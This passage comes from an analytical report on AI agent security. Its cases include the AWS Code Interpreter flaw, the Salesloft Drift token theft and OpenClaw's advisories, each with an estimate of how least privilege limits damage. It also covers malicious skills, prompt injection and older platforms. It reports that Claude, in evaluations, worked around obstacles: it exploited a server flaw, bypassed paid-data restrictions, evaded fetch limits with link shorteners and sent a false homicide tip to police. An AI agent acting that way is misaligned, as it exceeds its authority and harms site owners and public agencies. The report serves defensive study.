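AWS described the consequences more modestly. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), at worst, an attacker could redirect package downloads to their own server or expose files from the sandbox. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), on a second flaw, says that an authenticated user might run commands "within the Code Interpreter sandbox". Neither notice discusses the attached role. Both are accurate about the sandbox, which "held as it is designed to do", according to Mitch Ashley, an industry analyst whom Smith quotes. But a customer who read only these notices could easily miss the larger danger, which was that the credentials were inside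 the sandbox.

AWS took two attempts to fix the flaw. In April 2026 it replaced its list of forbidden characters with a pattern that every name had to match, which followed the principle of fail-safe defaults. But the pattern accepted almost anything in one optional part of a name, and Garcia got a command past the check by putting it there. In July AWS tightened the pattern and made the shell treat the whole name as plain text. Customers who installed the April version promptly were therefore still exposed for about three months.

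AWS told customers who could not upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated text to the function. That advice is hard to follow with a coding agent, because choosing packages is often part of its job. For the first flaw, AWS suggested a fixed list of approved packages, which could work for an agent with predictable tasks.

Least privilege would have limited the damage here even if nobody knew about the bug. An interpreter with no role attached has no credentials to steal, and one whose role can read a single folder exposes only that folder. These limits would also have held during the months between the two repairs. Letting credentials expire quickly is a weaker safeguard, since an attacker who can still run commands can request new ones.

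### The Salesloft Drift theft

The largest of the five cases was a real theft, and the attackers apparently did not need to deceive a model. The software company Salesloft owned Drift, an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and find sales leads. To be useful to a sales team, Drift also needed access to the team's other systems, above all Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

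Salesloft, citing an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, said intruders had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. The public account does not explain how they first entered the GitHub account, but the weakness was in an ordinary company's code hosting and cloud storage.

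The tokens were far more valuable than anything in the chat product itself. Each one let its holder use the access that a customer had granted to Drift. Salesloft kept the tokens of hundreds of customers in one place, so a single intrusion reached all of them, even though each customer had decided separately to connect Drift.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between August 8 and at least August 18. They then searched the data for further credentials, such as passwords and keys for AWS and the data platform Snowflake. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. It also found that the attackers had used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google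 Workspace accounts.

In this search for credentials, real attackers carried out the second round of the blast-radius count. *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (2025) gives an example from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The attackers had copied the text of its support tickets, where customers sometimes paste logs or keys. Cloudflare searched the same text and found 104 of its own access tokens, which nobody who approved the Drift connection had meant to make available to a chat product. Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all.

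On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Google later advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised, including tokens for services other than Salesforce. Cancelling the tokens ended the access, but customers still had to find and replace any secrets in the records that had already been copied.

Customers could have reduced the loss by giving Drift's Salesforce account access to fewer kinds of record. A product that collects sales leads has a good reason to create contacts and look them up, but probably little reason to export years of support tickets. Customers could also have restricted the token to the network addresses from which Drift normally connects. Okta, which sells login services, had done this. It reported that someone tried the stolen token against its Salesforce account and failed because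 the connection came from an unapproved address.

The address restriction would not have stopped attackers who sent their requests through Drift's servers, but restricting the records works wherever a request comes from. Neither measure depends on the quality of Drift's model, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would have made no difference to the theft.

### Unintended actions without an attacker

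Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had asked it to. The cases fall into four groups: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

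The weakness was mostly in the model's judgment. According to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), the agents had been given problems to solve by searching online. When something blocked the way to an answer, the model looked for another route instead of stopping. Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, according to the article.

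Claude had a connection to the open internet but no special authority over these sites. Anyone with such a connection can fill in a public form or run commands on a badly protected server. This case differs from the other four, where the damage depended on credentials that somebody had issued to a program.

In the best-known of Claude's unintended actions on US government websites, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a tip saying that it might have information about a homicide. It claimed to remember someone who matched a description, and it left the name and contact fields empty (Prokerala, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", *Fortune* reported in October 2026. Anthropic judged that the actions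 had minimal effect in the real world, but a more credible false lead could have taken up detectives' time.

Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. This blunt limit prevents all four kinds of action, but also prevents evaluations of how a model behaves on the live web, where many customers use it.

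Some narrower limits would have helped with particular actions:

- A browser that could read pages but not submit forms would have blocked the false tip.
- A filter on the network that checked the final destination of each request would have dealt with the shortened links, provided that the model could not alter the filter.
- A list of approved sites would have prevented most of the rest, at the cost of much of the research the agents were supposed to do.

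Read-only access may not protect against the server flaw, because a faulty site may run a command when it receives what looks like a request for a page. Withholding the agent's credentials, the remedy that would have helped most in the AWS case, would have changed little here because the sites were open to the public. Anthropic left out details that would let outsiders judge each limit more precisely, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the sites and partly because the organisations asked it to.

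### Unknown rates and unreported successes

Case reports explain how damage spreads but give almost no idea of how often it happens, because researchers publish the attacks that worked. To find out whether narrow grants reduce harm, researchers would need to know how many agents have broad grants, how many have narrow ones, and how many in each group came to serious harm after a flaw. The published cases cover only a few agents that had broad grants and bad outcomes.

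Anthropic is one of the few companies to have published how many transcripts it searched for incidents, and its figures show how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. These were more serious than the events in the October report. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then ran an automatic scan of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, which picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other incident as severe.

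| Transcripts searched | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 141,000 from security tests with possible internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| About 481 million of all kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is more than 2,500 times the lowest, though both are calculated from the same few incidents. None of the three rates applies to agents in everyday use. The models in the security tests ran without the safeguards of released versions, and Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration mistake. The largest set includes many transcripts in which the model could not have reached anyone's system.

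When a narrow grant stops an attack, there is little to report. If an AWS customer's interpreter had no role attached, a malicious package name would have stolen no credentials, and the customer might never have learned of the attempt. The failed intrusion at Okta came to light because hundreds of companies were already searching their logs for the same stolen tokens. Other failed attacks have presumably gone unnoticed, so the published record understates how well narrow grants work. It also omits their drawbacks, such as work an agent could not finish because it lacked a permission.

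The effects of narrower grants in the first three cases are inferences from how the systems worked, and a blocked attacker might have found a way around the barrier. Okta's experience comes from only one company, but it is stronger evidence because the thieves tried the same kind of token against a customer that had set one more limit.

| Case | Weakness | Authority behind it | Harm | Fix | Likely effect of a narrower grant |
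|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw gateway token, January 2026 | A web page sent the token to an address taken from a link | Control of the agent, its approvals and its sandbox setting | Demonstrated: commands on the owner's computer | Confirmation before connecting to a new gateway | Messages and some tools exposed, but safeguards still on |
| Claw Chain, April 2026 | Gaps in file and command checks, and an unverified claim of ownership | The owner's settings and files on the host | Described by researchers: stolen credentials and lasting changes | Patches, including separate tokens for owners and other callers | File flaws contained, but not the false claim of ownership |
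| AWS credentials, disclosed September 2026 | Text in a package name ran as a command | Whatever role the customer had attached | Demonstrated: retrieval of the role's credentials | Two rounds of repairs, in April and July | No credentials to take, or access to very little |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Intruders took stored tokens from the supplier | Customers' Salesforce records and some mailboxes | Actual: data theft, with more than 700 organisations potentially affected | Cancelled tokens and replaced credentials | Fewer records exposed, or the token refused, as at Okta |
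| Claude on real websites, October 2026 | The model worked around obstacles | An open internet connection | Actual: a false police tip and other actions that Anthropic judged minor | No live internet in internal evaluations | Forms and disguised links blocked, but some server flaws still reachable |

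## Vulnerability records, code audits and internet scans

Each case report covers one chain of events. To find out which parts of an agent runtime fail most often, researchers have classified hundreds of published advisories, audited source code, scanned the internet for exposed installations and searched for malicious skills. Most of this work concerns OpenClaw. The counts show where barriers fail but provide little information about the authority each barrier protects, which determined most of the damage in the case reports.

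### Where the published flaws are

OpenClaw's maintainers published 470 advisories between January 31 and April 15, 2026. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu of Texas A&M University sorted them by the interface where the faulty operation took place. They had already sorted 190 of the advisories in February, so they could compare the results from the two dates.

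| Where the flaw was | Advisories by April | Share | Share in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% | 21.1% |
| Message channels | 119 | 25.3% | 18.4% |
| Command policy | 77 | 16.4% | 24.2% |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| Sandbox boundary | 39 | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Model context | 11 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Host system, model provider and links between agents | 6 | 1.3% | 0% |

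The gateway had the most advisories and the most serious ones, with 54 of its 121 rated high or critical. An intruder who controls the gateway can reach all the parts it connects.

Many of the channel flaws arose because OpenClaw identified senders by names that users can change. An OpenClaw owner can list the people who may send the agent instructions. Most chat services give each account a permanent identifier as well as a changeable name, but several of OpenClaw's connectors checked the name against the list. A stranger could therefore take a trusted person's name and instruct the agent. In the February set, 13 advisories had this cause, affecting services such as Telegram, Discord and iMessage. OpenClaw's tests for Telegram had treated matching by username as a feature, and the fix reversed the test to require that such messages be blocked. Different developers had written the connectors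 separately, and Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws.

One design decision in the command policy also led to many advisories. The policy decides whether a command may run by checking its text, but the shell interprets that text afterwards and may do so differently. In late February OpenClaw fixed three such gaps as separate bugs. In one, the shell joined pieces of text that the policy had checked separately. In another, approval of a general-purpose program also covered the other programs it could start. In the third, the policy blocked a forbidden option only if its name appeared in full. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest starting approved programs directly, without a shell, so that there is no second interpretation.

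The sandbox flaws arose more simply, because OpenClaw passed settings to Docker, a common program for isolating other software, without checking them. Docker's defaults were fairly safe, but anyone who could influence the settings could connect the sandbox to the host. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, because there had been almost no checking code to correct.

The 470 advisories therefore do not show that there were 470 independent mistakes. Each group's share also depends on where researchers look. The command policy group was the largest in February but only the third largest in April, although its count had risen from 46 to 77. Researchers had probably turned to the gateway and the channels.

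### Checks that each layer makes alone

Severity ratings assess flaws one at a time, so they can understate the risk of flaws used together. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together led from a single tool call to control of the host. The model could choose the gateway address the runtime connected to, and the runtime sent its token there. Whoever received the token could remotely change the list of programs that OpenClaw ran without asking, and then run their own. The January token theft followed a similar path but started with a link in the owner's browser.

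Each layer relied on an assumption that was reasonable by itself. The messaging layer relied on its callers to supply safe addresses, and the code that handled remote commands treated anyone who could run a command as also allowed to change the rules for commands. No part of the runtime checked the whole request, from the tool call to the program on the host.

According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the main structural pattern in the advisories is that each layer, and often each function, has its own rules for whom to trust. Repairing one layer leaves the same assumptions in the others. The researchers propose a common check of who started a request and what it would do, applied wherever the request passes from one layer to the next. This is close to Anderson's reference monitor, and it is similarly difficult to ensure that no request bypasses it.

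In September 2026 OpenClaw announced the results of a later audit by Trail of Bits, a security company. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the announcement, the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities and found a related fault: permissions often failed to carry over from one step of an agent's work to the next.

Suppose the shop lets a trainee use the assistant to look up orders but not to issue refunds. The trainee asks it to settle a complaint, and the assistant gives part of the job to a sub-agent. If the runtime no longer has a record of who made the request, the sub-agent may issue a refund with the owner's authority. The assistant has then become a confused deputy, although each check may have worked correctly on the information available to it. In a capability system, the sub-agent would receive only the trainee's authority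 to look up orders, so it could not issue a refund even if that record were lost.

The auditors also found that the runtime sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule for one name could miss another. Some checks examined a different resource or action from the one the runtime later used, much as in Claw Chain. ClawBeat also describes the lesson that a long-running agent must lose a permission as soon as the owner revokes it, even mid-task.

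None of the 24 vulnerabilities was critical, two were high, 16 were medium and six were low. The lack of critical findings is weak evidence that OpenClaw had become safer. Among 446 earlier advisories with ratings, 12 were critical, or 2.7%. If that share had stayed the same, 24 new flaws would include no critical ones about half the time:

(1 − 12/446)²⁴ ≈ 0.52

The number of high ratings is more informative. The auditors rated only two of the 24 findings high, compared with about seven expected at the earlier share of 30%. The worst flaws may already have been gone, or the auditors may have rated flaws more cautiously than earlier reporters did. Before the announcement, OpenClaw fixed all the findings that required action.

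### What advisories leave out

Only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) concern the model's context, which is everything the model reads during a session. People seldom file advisories for prompt injection, so this share does not measure how dangerous it is.

An advisory normally describes a fault in certain versions of a program that a later version corrects. A model's tendency to obey a sentence in a customer's email is not specific to any version of OpenClaw, and no patch removes it. OpenClaw therefore closes reports of prompt injection that involve no other failure. The few prompt injection reports that became advisories mostly concern places where the runtime gave outside text an unusually trusted position. In one, it put descriptions of Slack channels into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any message. In another, a message from one agent session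 to a second looked exactly like an instruction from the user. OpenClaw now labels such messages with their origin.

The classification method lowers the figure further. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted flaws by where the faulty operation took place, regardless of what the attacker had to do first. A flaw in the gateway counts as a gateway flaw even if the attacker would need a prompt injection to produce the tool call that triggers it. They note that some of the browser flaws are hard to exploit widely without prompt injection.

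A successful injection may also involve no reportable flaw. For example, a false complaint could lead the shop's assistant to refund the wrong order with a valid tool call. Each advisory describes one flaw, however many people exploit it, so an attack that works every day against thousands of agents could add nothing to the number of advisories.

Excess authority is missing from the records for a similar reason. The OpenClaw project lists "if I already have the token I can do bad things" among its examples of mistaken reports. The project is right that having a token does not bypass a login, but the harm also depends on how much the token permits, as the January case showed. A token's scope is a design decision, so an advisory database will usually list the ways to steal a token but not how much access it gives.

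### What code analysis can find

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether automatic tools could have found OpenClaw's flaws before people reported them. The researchers used static analysis tools, which examine source code without running it and raise an alert when the code matches a rule.

The University at Buffalo group collected 602 advisories published up to May 15, 2026. They needed the code as it was just before each repair, but could not identify the repair for 130 advisories. Another 26 involved no code in the languages their tools could scan, which left 446.

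To decide what to look for, Zhang and colleagues started from STRIDE, a checklist of threats that Microsoft published. At each point where outside data enters a trusted part of the runtime, they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which component was supposed to protect it. This gave them five categories:

- prompt handling
- execution of tools and skills
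- permissions and isolation
- network communication
- authentication and authorisation

The weaknesses were mostly familiar from other software. The most common was authorisation bypass (77 advisories), followed by path traversal (31), in which a program reaches files outside its permitted folder, and command injection (30).

The researchers wrote new rules using only the 229 advisories from before April 1. They then ran the tools once on the 217 later advisories, which they had not looked at while writing the rules.

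| Tool | Later advisories detected with standard rules | With the added agent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

Even together, the two sets of standard rules detected only 31.3%. They were written mainly for ordinary web applications, which do not load skills or put a working folder's name into a prompt. The difference was greatest for flaws in which a link inside a permitted folder leads to a file outside it. Across all 446 advisories, Semgrep's standard rules detected none of the 15 flaws of this type, and the added rules detected 13.

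The new rules performed about as well on the later advisories as on those the researchers had used to write them, so they were not simply fitted to old bugs. But the test was lenient, because it counted an alert anywhere in a file that the repair had changed as a detection, even if the alert concerned different code. It also included no files without known flaws, so it could not measure how often the rules raised false alarms.

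The researchers ran Semgrep and CodeQL on all of OpenClaw's code as it stood in June. Semgrep produced 3,473 alerts and CodeQL 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 alerts from each tool and judged three from each correct, or 12%. At that rate, someone who checked every Semgrep alert would find about 420 correct ones and discard more than 3,000. The true rate may be lower, because the rules that raised the most alerts had no correct ones in the sample. The reviewer counted an alert as correct if the code had the weakness the rule described, but nobody had shown that an attacker could exploit any of these weaknesses.

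The tools were worst at finding flaws that depend on what the developers intended. An incomplete list of forbidden items looks the same in code as a complete one, and the improved tools detected only 37.5% and 50% of those flaws. The same problem limits how much code analysis can help with least privilege. A tool can detect that a function lacks a permission check, but it cannot determine that the shop's assistant should never have had access to the backups unless someone has written that down.

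### Counting exposed installations

Companies such as Censys regularly connect to addresses across the public internet and record which programs respond. On January 31, 2026, Censys found 21,639 OpenClaw installations, according to SecurityWeek. AISLE, a company that makes an AI tool for finding software flaws, later cited more than 42,000, and the security company CertiK reported more than 135,000. The highest published counts exceed 500,000.

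Some of the increase in exposed copies is real. The January count came two days after the project took the name OpenClaw. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agent platforms, reports that the project gained 60,000 GitHub stars in the first four days and had 335,000 by March 24. Stars measure attention rather than installations, but a program that grew this quickly could easily have had several times as many exposed copies in March as in January.

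Counts also depend on the scanning method. Scanners try different ports, the numbered entry points on a computer, and use different tests to recognise a program from its response. A strict test misses copies that run behind other software, while a loose one may include some of the more than 50 programs derived from OpenClaw, or decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

Counts also differ in how they treat computers found more than once. Home internet connections often change address, so a count of every address found in a month may include one computer several times. A scan on a single day avoids most of this duplication but misses computers that are switched off.

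Finally, an installation that answers a scanner may still be secure. It may ask for a password and run a fully repaired version. Let R be the number of answers a scanner records, d the average number of times it counts each installation, and s the share of installations that would let a stranger in. The number open to attack is then

E = (R / d) × s

For example, suppose a scanner records 135,000 responses, counts each installation 1.5 times on average, and one installation in five would give a stranger access. Then there are 90,000 installations, and 18,000 of them are open to attack. Both ratios are invented, and published counts rarely come with enough information to replace them. Zhang and colleagues cite research that found tens of thousands of installations exposed and open to remote code execution. That number is alarming, but it is well below the highest totals.

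Scans also miss installations that keep the gateway's local-only default, although the January token flaw affected them too.

A scan also can't detect what an agent is able to do. A test copy with no accounts attached returns the same response as an assistant with a company's payment keys. CertiK advises owners to keep the gateway closed to other machines and to run the agent in an isolated environment, under an account without administrator rights. Closing the gateway removes an installation from the scan's count, and the restricted account limits the damage if an attacker gets in some other way.

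### Malicious skills

OpenClaw users can download skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In the first large audit, the company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. The total rose to 1,184 as the investigation widened, according to Li and colleagues. This increase does not show whether malicious skills became more common, because the investigators had searched more widely and the marketplace was changing. Calculating a rate from the later figure would require the number of skills examined.

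Suwansathit and colleagues analysed in detail one malicious skill that claimed to provide stock prices from Yahoo Finance but did nothing with stock prices. Its instructions said that the user first had to install an extra program, and the agent passed this on as it would any other requirement. A user who trusted the agent and followed the instructions installed malware. The malware was stored elsewhere on the internet, so a scan of the skill's own files would have found nothing to run.

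This attack avoided OpenClaw's command policy because the user ran the program, and a sandbox for the agent would not have helped for the same reason. OpenClaw loaded the skill's text into the model's input with the same standing as the owner's instructions, and it had no signature to verify who had written the skill or whether anyone had altered it. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend reviewing skills before publication, adding signatures, and labelling third-party text so that the model can treat it with more caution. Narrower permissions for the agent would have protected the accounts it uses, but they would not have limited the malware, which ran with the user's authority.

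Other skills are dangerous because they were written carelessly. Zhang and colleagues mention hundreds that leak credentials through the text the model reads. They also cite a report by the security company Snyk whose title gives a figure of 36% for malware and prompt injection in agent skills. That is three times Koi Security's rate, but the two companies counted different things. Snyk's figure includes problems other than malware, so it does not measure the chance of downloading malware.

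Automatic scanners also flag harmless skills. In one month in spring 2026, OpenClaw's team closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub, and about 460 were appeals over skills that an automatic check had wrongly flagged. The appeals include only authors who complained, so they do not give the scanner's error rate, but they show that a count of suspicious skills cannot be treated as a count of malicious ones.

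The number of malicious skills does not measure the number of victims, because a skill may have no users or thousands. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further discoveries in June, including two programs that steal data from Mac computers.

### One famous project and many automatic searchers

The Texas A&M and Buffalo studies are not fully independent, because both took their advisories from OpenClaw's public records and their collection periods overlapped by two and a half months. The many authorisation flaws reported in both studies are largely the same flaws.

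OpenClaw also receives far more attention than most software. By August 26, 2026, it had about 388,000 stars, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. One maintainer told GitHub that some contributors ran automated systems that were "just mining everything for issues", and another maintainer had taken up security work to get the founder's attention. The founder describes each published flaw in OpenClaw as a "career trophy" for the person who found it. A little-known agent with the same code quality would have far fewer advisories.

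AI tools have increased the number of reports further. AISLE, which has an interest in publicising its work, says that its AI analyser found the flaws behind 15 of the 73 OpenClaw advisories published by mid-February, or 21%. The Trail of Bits audit also used AI tools, alongside human review. It was part of Patch the Planet, a programme with OpenAI that looks for flaws in open-source software. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in its first week. By a later count, it had reported 2,055 issues in 72 projects, which had accepted 472 patches.

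Many other reports are invalid. Between January 10 and April 30, people filed 1,309 security reports about OpenClaw. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 marked critical. Trail of Bits quotes an open-source maintainer who had a similar experience with other AI-written reports, which usually identified a real bug but were "almost always wrong about the security model of our project."

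OpenClaw's maintainers decided which reports were valid, and a low number of published flaws helps the project's reputation. Some reports they closed may describe designs that others would consider unsafe. Still, treating all 1,309 reports as real flaws would be much less accurate than accepting the maintainers' decisions. Totals for the same project also vary widely with the counting rules. Li and colleagues cite public trackers with more than ten CVE numbers by April, while CertiK counted more than 100 by March.

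OpenClaw published roughly 12 advisories a day in the last 12 days of February (150 in all), and roughly four a day between April 15 and May 15, when the cumulative total rose from 470 to 602. OpenClaw credits its security work for a decline in incoming reports. That may be part of the explanation, but people may also have already found the easiest flaws, and some may have lost interest in looking.

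A standard way to estimate how many flaws remain is to compare independent searches. If two teams find 50 and 40 flaws, and 20 of them are the same, the estimated total is 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100, of which the teams have found 70. A small overlap would suggest that many more remain. The public record does not allow this calculation for OpenClaw, because it normally has one advisory per flaw, however many people found it. Even with a record of who found each flaw, the estimate would be too low if all the teams used similar AI tools, which would tend to find and miss the same flaws.

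Comparisons with other agents are harder still. Zhang and colleagues tested only OpenClaw, though they expect their categories to suit Nanobot and similar programs, which have the same kinds of components. If Nanobot has few advisories, its code may be better, or fewer people may have looked for vulnerabilities.

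## The record of earlier software platforms

OpenClaw has existed for about a year, too short a time to show whether narrower permissions reduce harm. Several older platforms also let outsiders add code to software people already used, and some at first gave that code all the user's authority. Their owners later restricted that authority, and researchers measured the effects of a few of these reforms.

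### Office macros

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. Office users write macros to save time on jobs such as unmerging every merged cell in a spreadsheet. But a macro runs with the authority of whoever opened the file, so it can also read that person's other files or download and start another program.

Criminals have used macros to install malware since the 1990s, according to Sophos' *Office macro security*. Before 2022, Office did not normally run a downloaded document's macros until the user clicked "Enable content" on a warning. That click gave the macro all of the user's access, so attackers wrote documents that urged readers to click. In early 2022 the security company Expel found that zipped scripts and Word documents with macros had started 82% of the incidents it classed as preparation for ransomware, according to IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft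 stops Office macros by default* (2022).

Microsoft changed the default that year. Windows already attached a label, the Mark of the Web, to files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that Office now blocks macros in labelled files and shows a warning with no button to enable them. To run a blocked macro, a user has to open the file's properties and tick a box. Macros still run if they come from a publisher or folder that the user or an administrator has marked as trusted. The change is an example of a fail-safe default but not of least privilege, because it made macros harder to start without reducing what they can do once running.

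Microsoft announced in February 2022 that Office would block macros from the web by default, withdrew the change after users complained, and restored it on July 27, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022). Businesses on the slowest update schedule received it in January 2023, and it does not cover Office for Mac.

The security company Proofpoint counted email campaigns that used macros, and Dataconomy (2022) reported that the number had fallen to about 21 by June 2022. Campaigns that used container files, such as disk images, rose from about 70 in October 2021 to nearly 200 in June. Attackers used containers to get around the Mark of the Web, on which Microsoft's macro block depends. Most users did not have the block until the end of July, so attackers had apparently begun to adapt when Microsoft announced it.

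Macro campaigns fell by two-thirds over 2022 and had almost disappeared by the middle of 2023, according to Computer Weekly (2023). Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* attributes the decline largely to Microsoft's block on macros and says that no single technique replaced them. Attackers experimented with old file types and new sequences of steps. Proofpoint counted campaigns, so its figures do not show how many fewer people installed malware.

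In ClickFix, a later technique, attackers trick users into copying, pasting and running a malicious command themselves. Microsoft (2025) reported heavy use of ClickFix that year, and SC Media, citing Microsoft's findings, called it the most common way for attackers to get in. Microsoft (2026) still describes such tricks as effective. The false Yahoo Finance skill on ClawHub similarly told the user to install malware. An agent with a shell makes this easier because the attacker only has to persuade the agent.

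### ActiveX controls and Java applets

In 1996 Microsoft let web pages install ActiveX controls, which were ordinary Windows programs that ran inside Internet Explorer with the user's full authority. Microsoft's main protection was a digital signature, which identified the publisher and showed that nobody had altered the code. The browser displayed the publisher's name and asked the user whether to install the control.

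A signature does not limit what a program can do. In 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, demonstrated an ActiveX control that added a bank transfer to the payments waiting in Quicken, a personal finance program with access to the user's bank. The control had no such access itself, but it could change Quicken's files, so the user would have sent the transfer with the next batch of genuine payments.

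ActiveX controls written without malicious intent were dangerous too. If a developer had marked a control as safe for web pages to use, any page could call it, and a flaw in the control could give the page the user's authority, making the control a confused deputy. Microsoft's remedy was a list of controls that Internet Explorer would refuse to load, which protected users only from flaws that someone had already reported.

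Java applets, which Sun Microsystems had introduced a year earlier, had much less authority by default. An applet ran in a sandbox, could not open the user's files, and could connect only to the server it came from. But the sandbox depended on checks throughout a large software library, and a mistake in one of them could let an applet escape the sandbox's restrictions. Criminals exploited a series of such mistakes in 2012 and 2013, and the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to turn Java off in their browsers. The sandbox had a sensible policy but failed Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to test completely. A signed applet could also leave the sandbox if the user agreed, which gave it much the same authority as an ActiveX control.

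Microsoft restricted ActiveX in stages. From 2004 Internet Explorer stopped pages from opening installation prompts on their own, and from 2006 it kept most installed controls switched off until the user allowed them. Microsoft's next browser, Edge, released in 2015, did not support ActiveX. Google removed support for the Java plug-in from Chrome the same year, and Oracle, which had bought Sun, dropped the plug-in in 2018. Websites were moving to features built into browsers over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline in attacks came from the restrictions.

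### Browser extensions

A browser extension adds a feature to the browser, such as ad blocking. Firefox extensions originally ran with the user's full authority and could read any file or start any program. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) examined 25 popular extensions to see how much of this authority they needed. The paper was mainly concerned with mistakes by honest developers, which a malicious website could exploit to take over an extension's authority.

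Of the 25 extensions, 22 (88%) needed less than full privileges. Only three needed to run arbitrary code on the user's computer, according to *Chrome extension system*, Mirian's class notes on the study. Barth and colleagues also found that 19 (76%) used interfaces more powerful than their jobs required, which made it difficult to reduce their privileges. For example, if an extension only has to save one setting but uses an interface that can write any file, blocking that interface breaks the extension. The browser must first offer a narrower way to save settings. The same problem arises when an agent uses a shell to rename a file.

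Barth and colleagues' sample of 25 was small, and even if they had chosen it at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 70% to 96%. But *Verified Security for Browser Extensions* (Livshits, Guha and Fredrikson, 2010) also found many extensions with excess privileges, including in browsers that tried to limit those privileges. Firefox also did not isolate extensions from one another. *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could therefore reuse the abilities of extensions the user had already installed.

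Google adopted the design that Barth and colleagues proposed for Chrome. It divides an extension into up to three parts:

- The content script reads and changes web pages. It is the part most exposed to attack and has almost no authority of its own.
- The core can use browser functions such as bookmarks, but only those that the developer listed in advance and the user approved at installation. It communicates with the content script through messages.
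- A native program, which few extensions include, can do anything the user can.

If the shop's assistant worked this way, the part that read customers' emails could not issue refunds. It could only send a message to another part that could. According to Mirian, the design delayed pages by 0.8 milliseconds and made access to a page's content 33% slower.

Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, then tested how well the design worked. They reviewed 100 Chrome extensions, half of them the most popular and half chosen at random, and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. In 27 extensions an attacker could take over the core and use all its permissions. Without a permission system, each of those flaws would have exposed everything the browser could do. With it, the results were less severe:

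| Most serious access an attacker could gain | Extensions |
|---|---|
| The content of all websites | 12 |
| Private data, such as browsing history, or particular sensitive websites | 8 |
| Websites without sensitive data, or minor annoyances | 3 |
| None | 4 |

Permissions therefore kept 15 of the 27 below full access to every website, although the flaws remained. This result covers what an attacker could have reached, and nobody knows how much real attackers would have taken. No study of agents has yet measured the effect of narrower grants as directly.

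Dividing extensions into parts was less reliable. Carlini and colleagues examined what an attacker could do by taking over content scripts that had no known flaws. In 23 of 61 extensions (38%), the script could send messages that made the core use some or all of the core's permissions. The developers had followed the division but written cores that would act as confused deputies. The division also did not help with 44 of the 50 flaws in cores, which came from data or scripts that the core received directly over unencrypted connections.

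The study also compared voluntary precautions with compulsory ones. Thirty-one extensions had flaws because their developers had ignored two simple practices that required no security expertise. Carlini and colleagues calculated that two bans on unsafe coding would remove 47 of the 50 core flaws. The bans would have broken 80 of the 100 extensions, but developers could have repaired all of them. Google adopted a slightly stricter policy in Chrome 18, at first for extensions that used new features. Contacting developers individually was slower. Of the 32 whom the researchers reached, 19 had fixed their flaws by February 2012. Mozilla followed Google in 2017, when it replaced Firefox's old extension system with one modelled on Chrome's.

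### Mobile apps

Android restricted the apps users installed from the start. Each app runs under its own account with few privileges and by default can open only its own files. It needs a permission to do anything else that could affect privacy or security. Android 2.2, released in 2010, had 134 permissions. Users saw an app's requests before installing it and could only accept them all or cancel, though many people paid the requests little attention.

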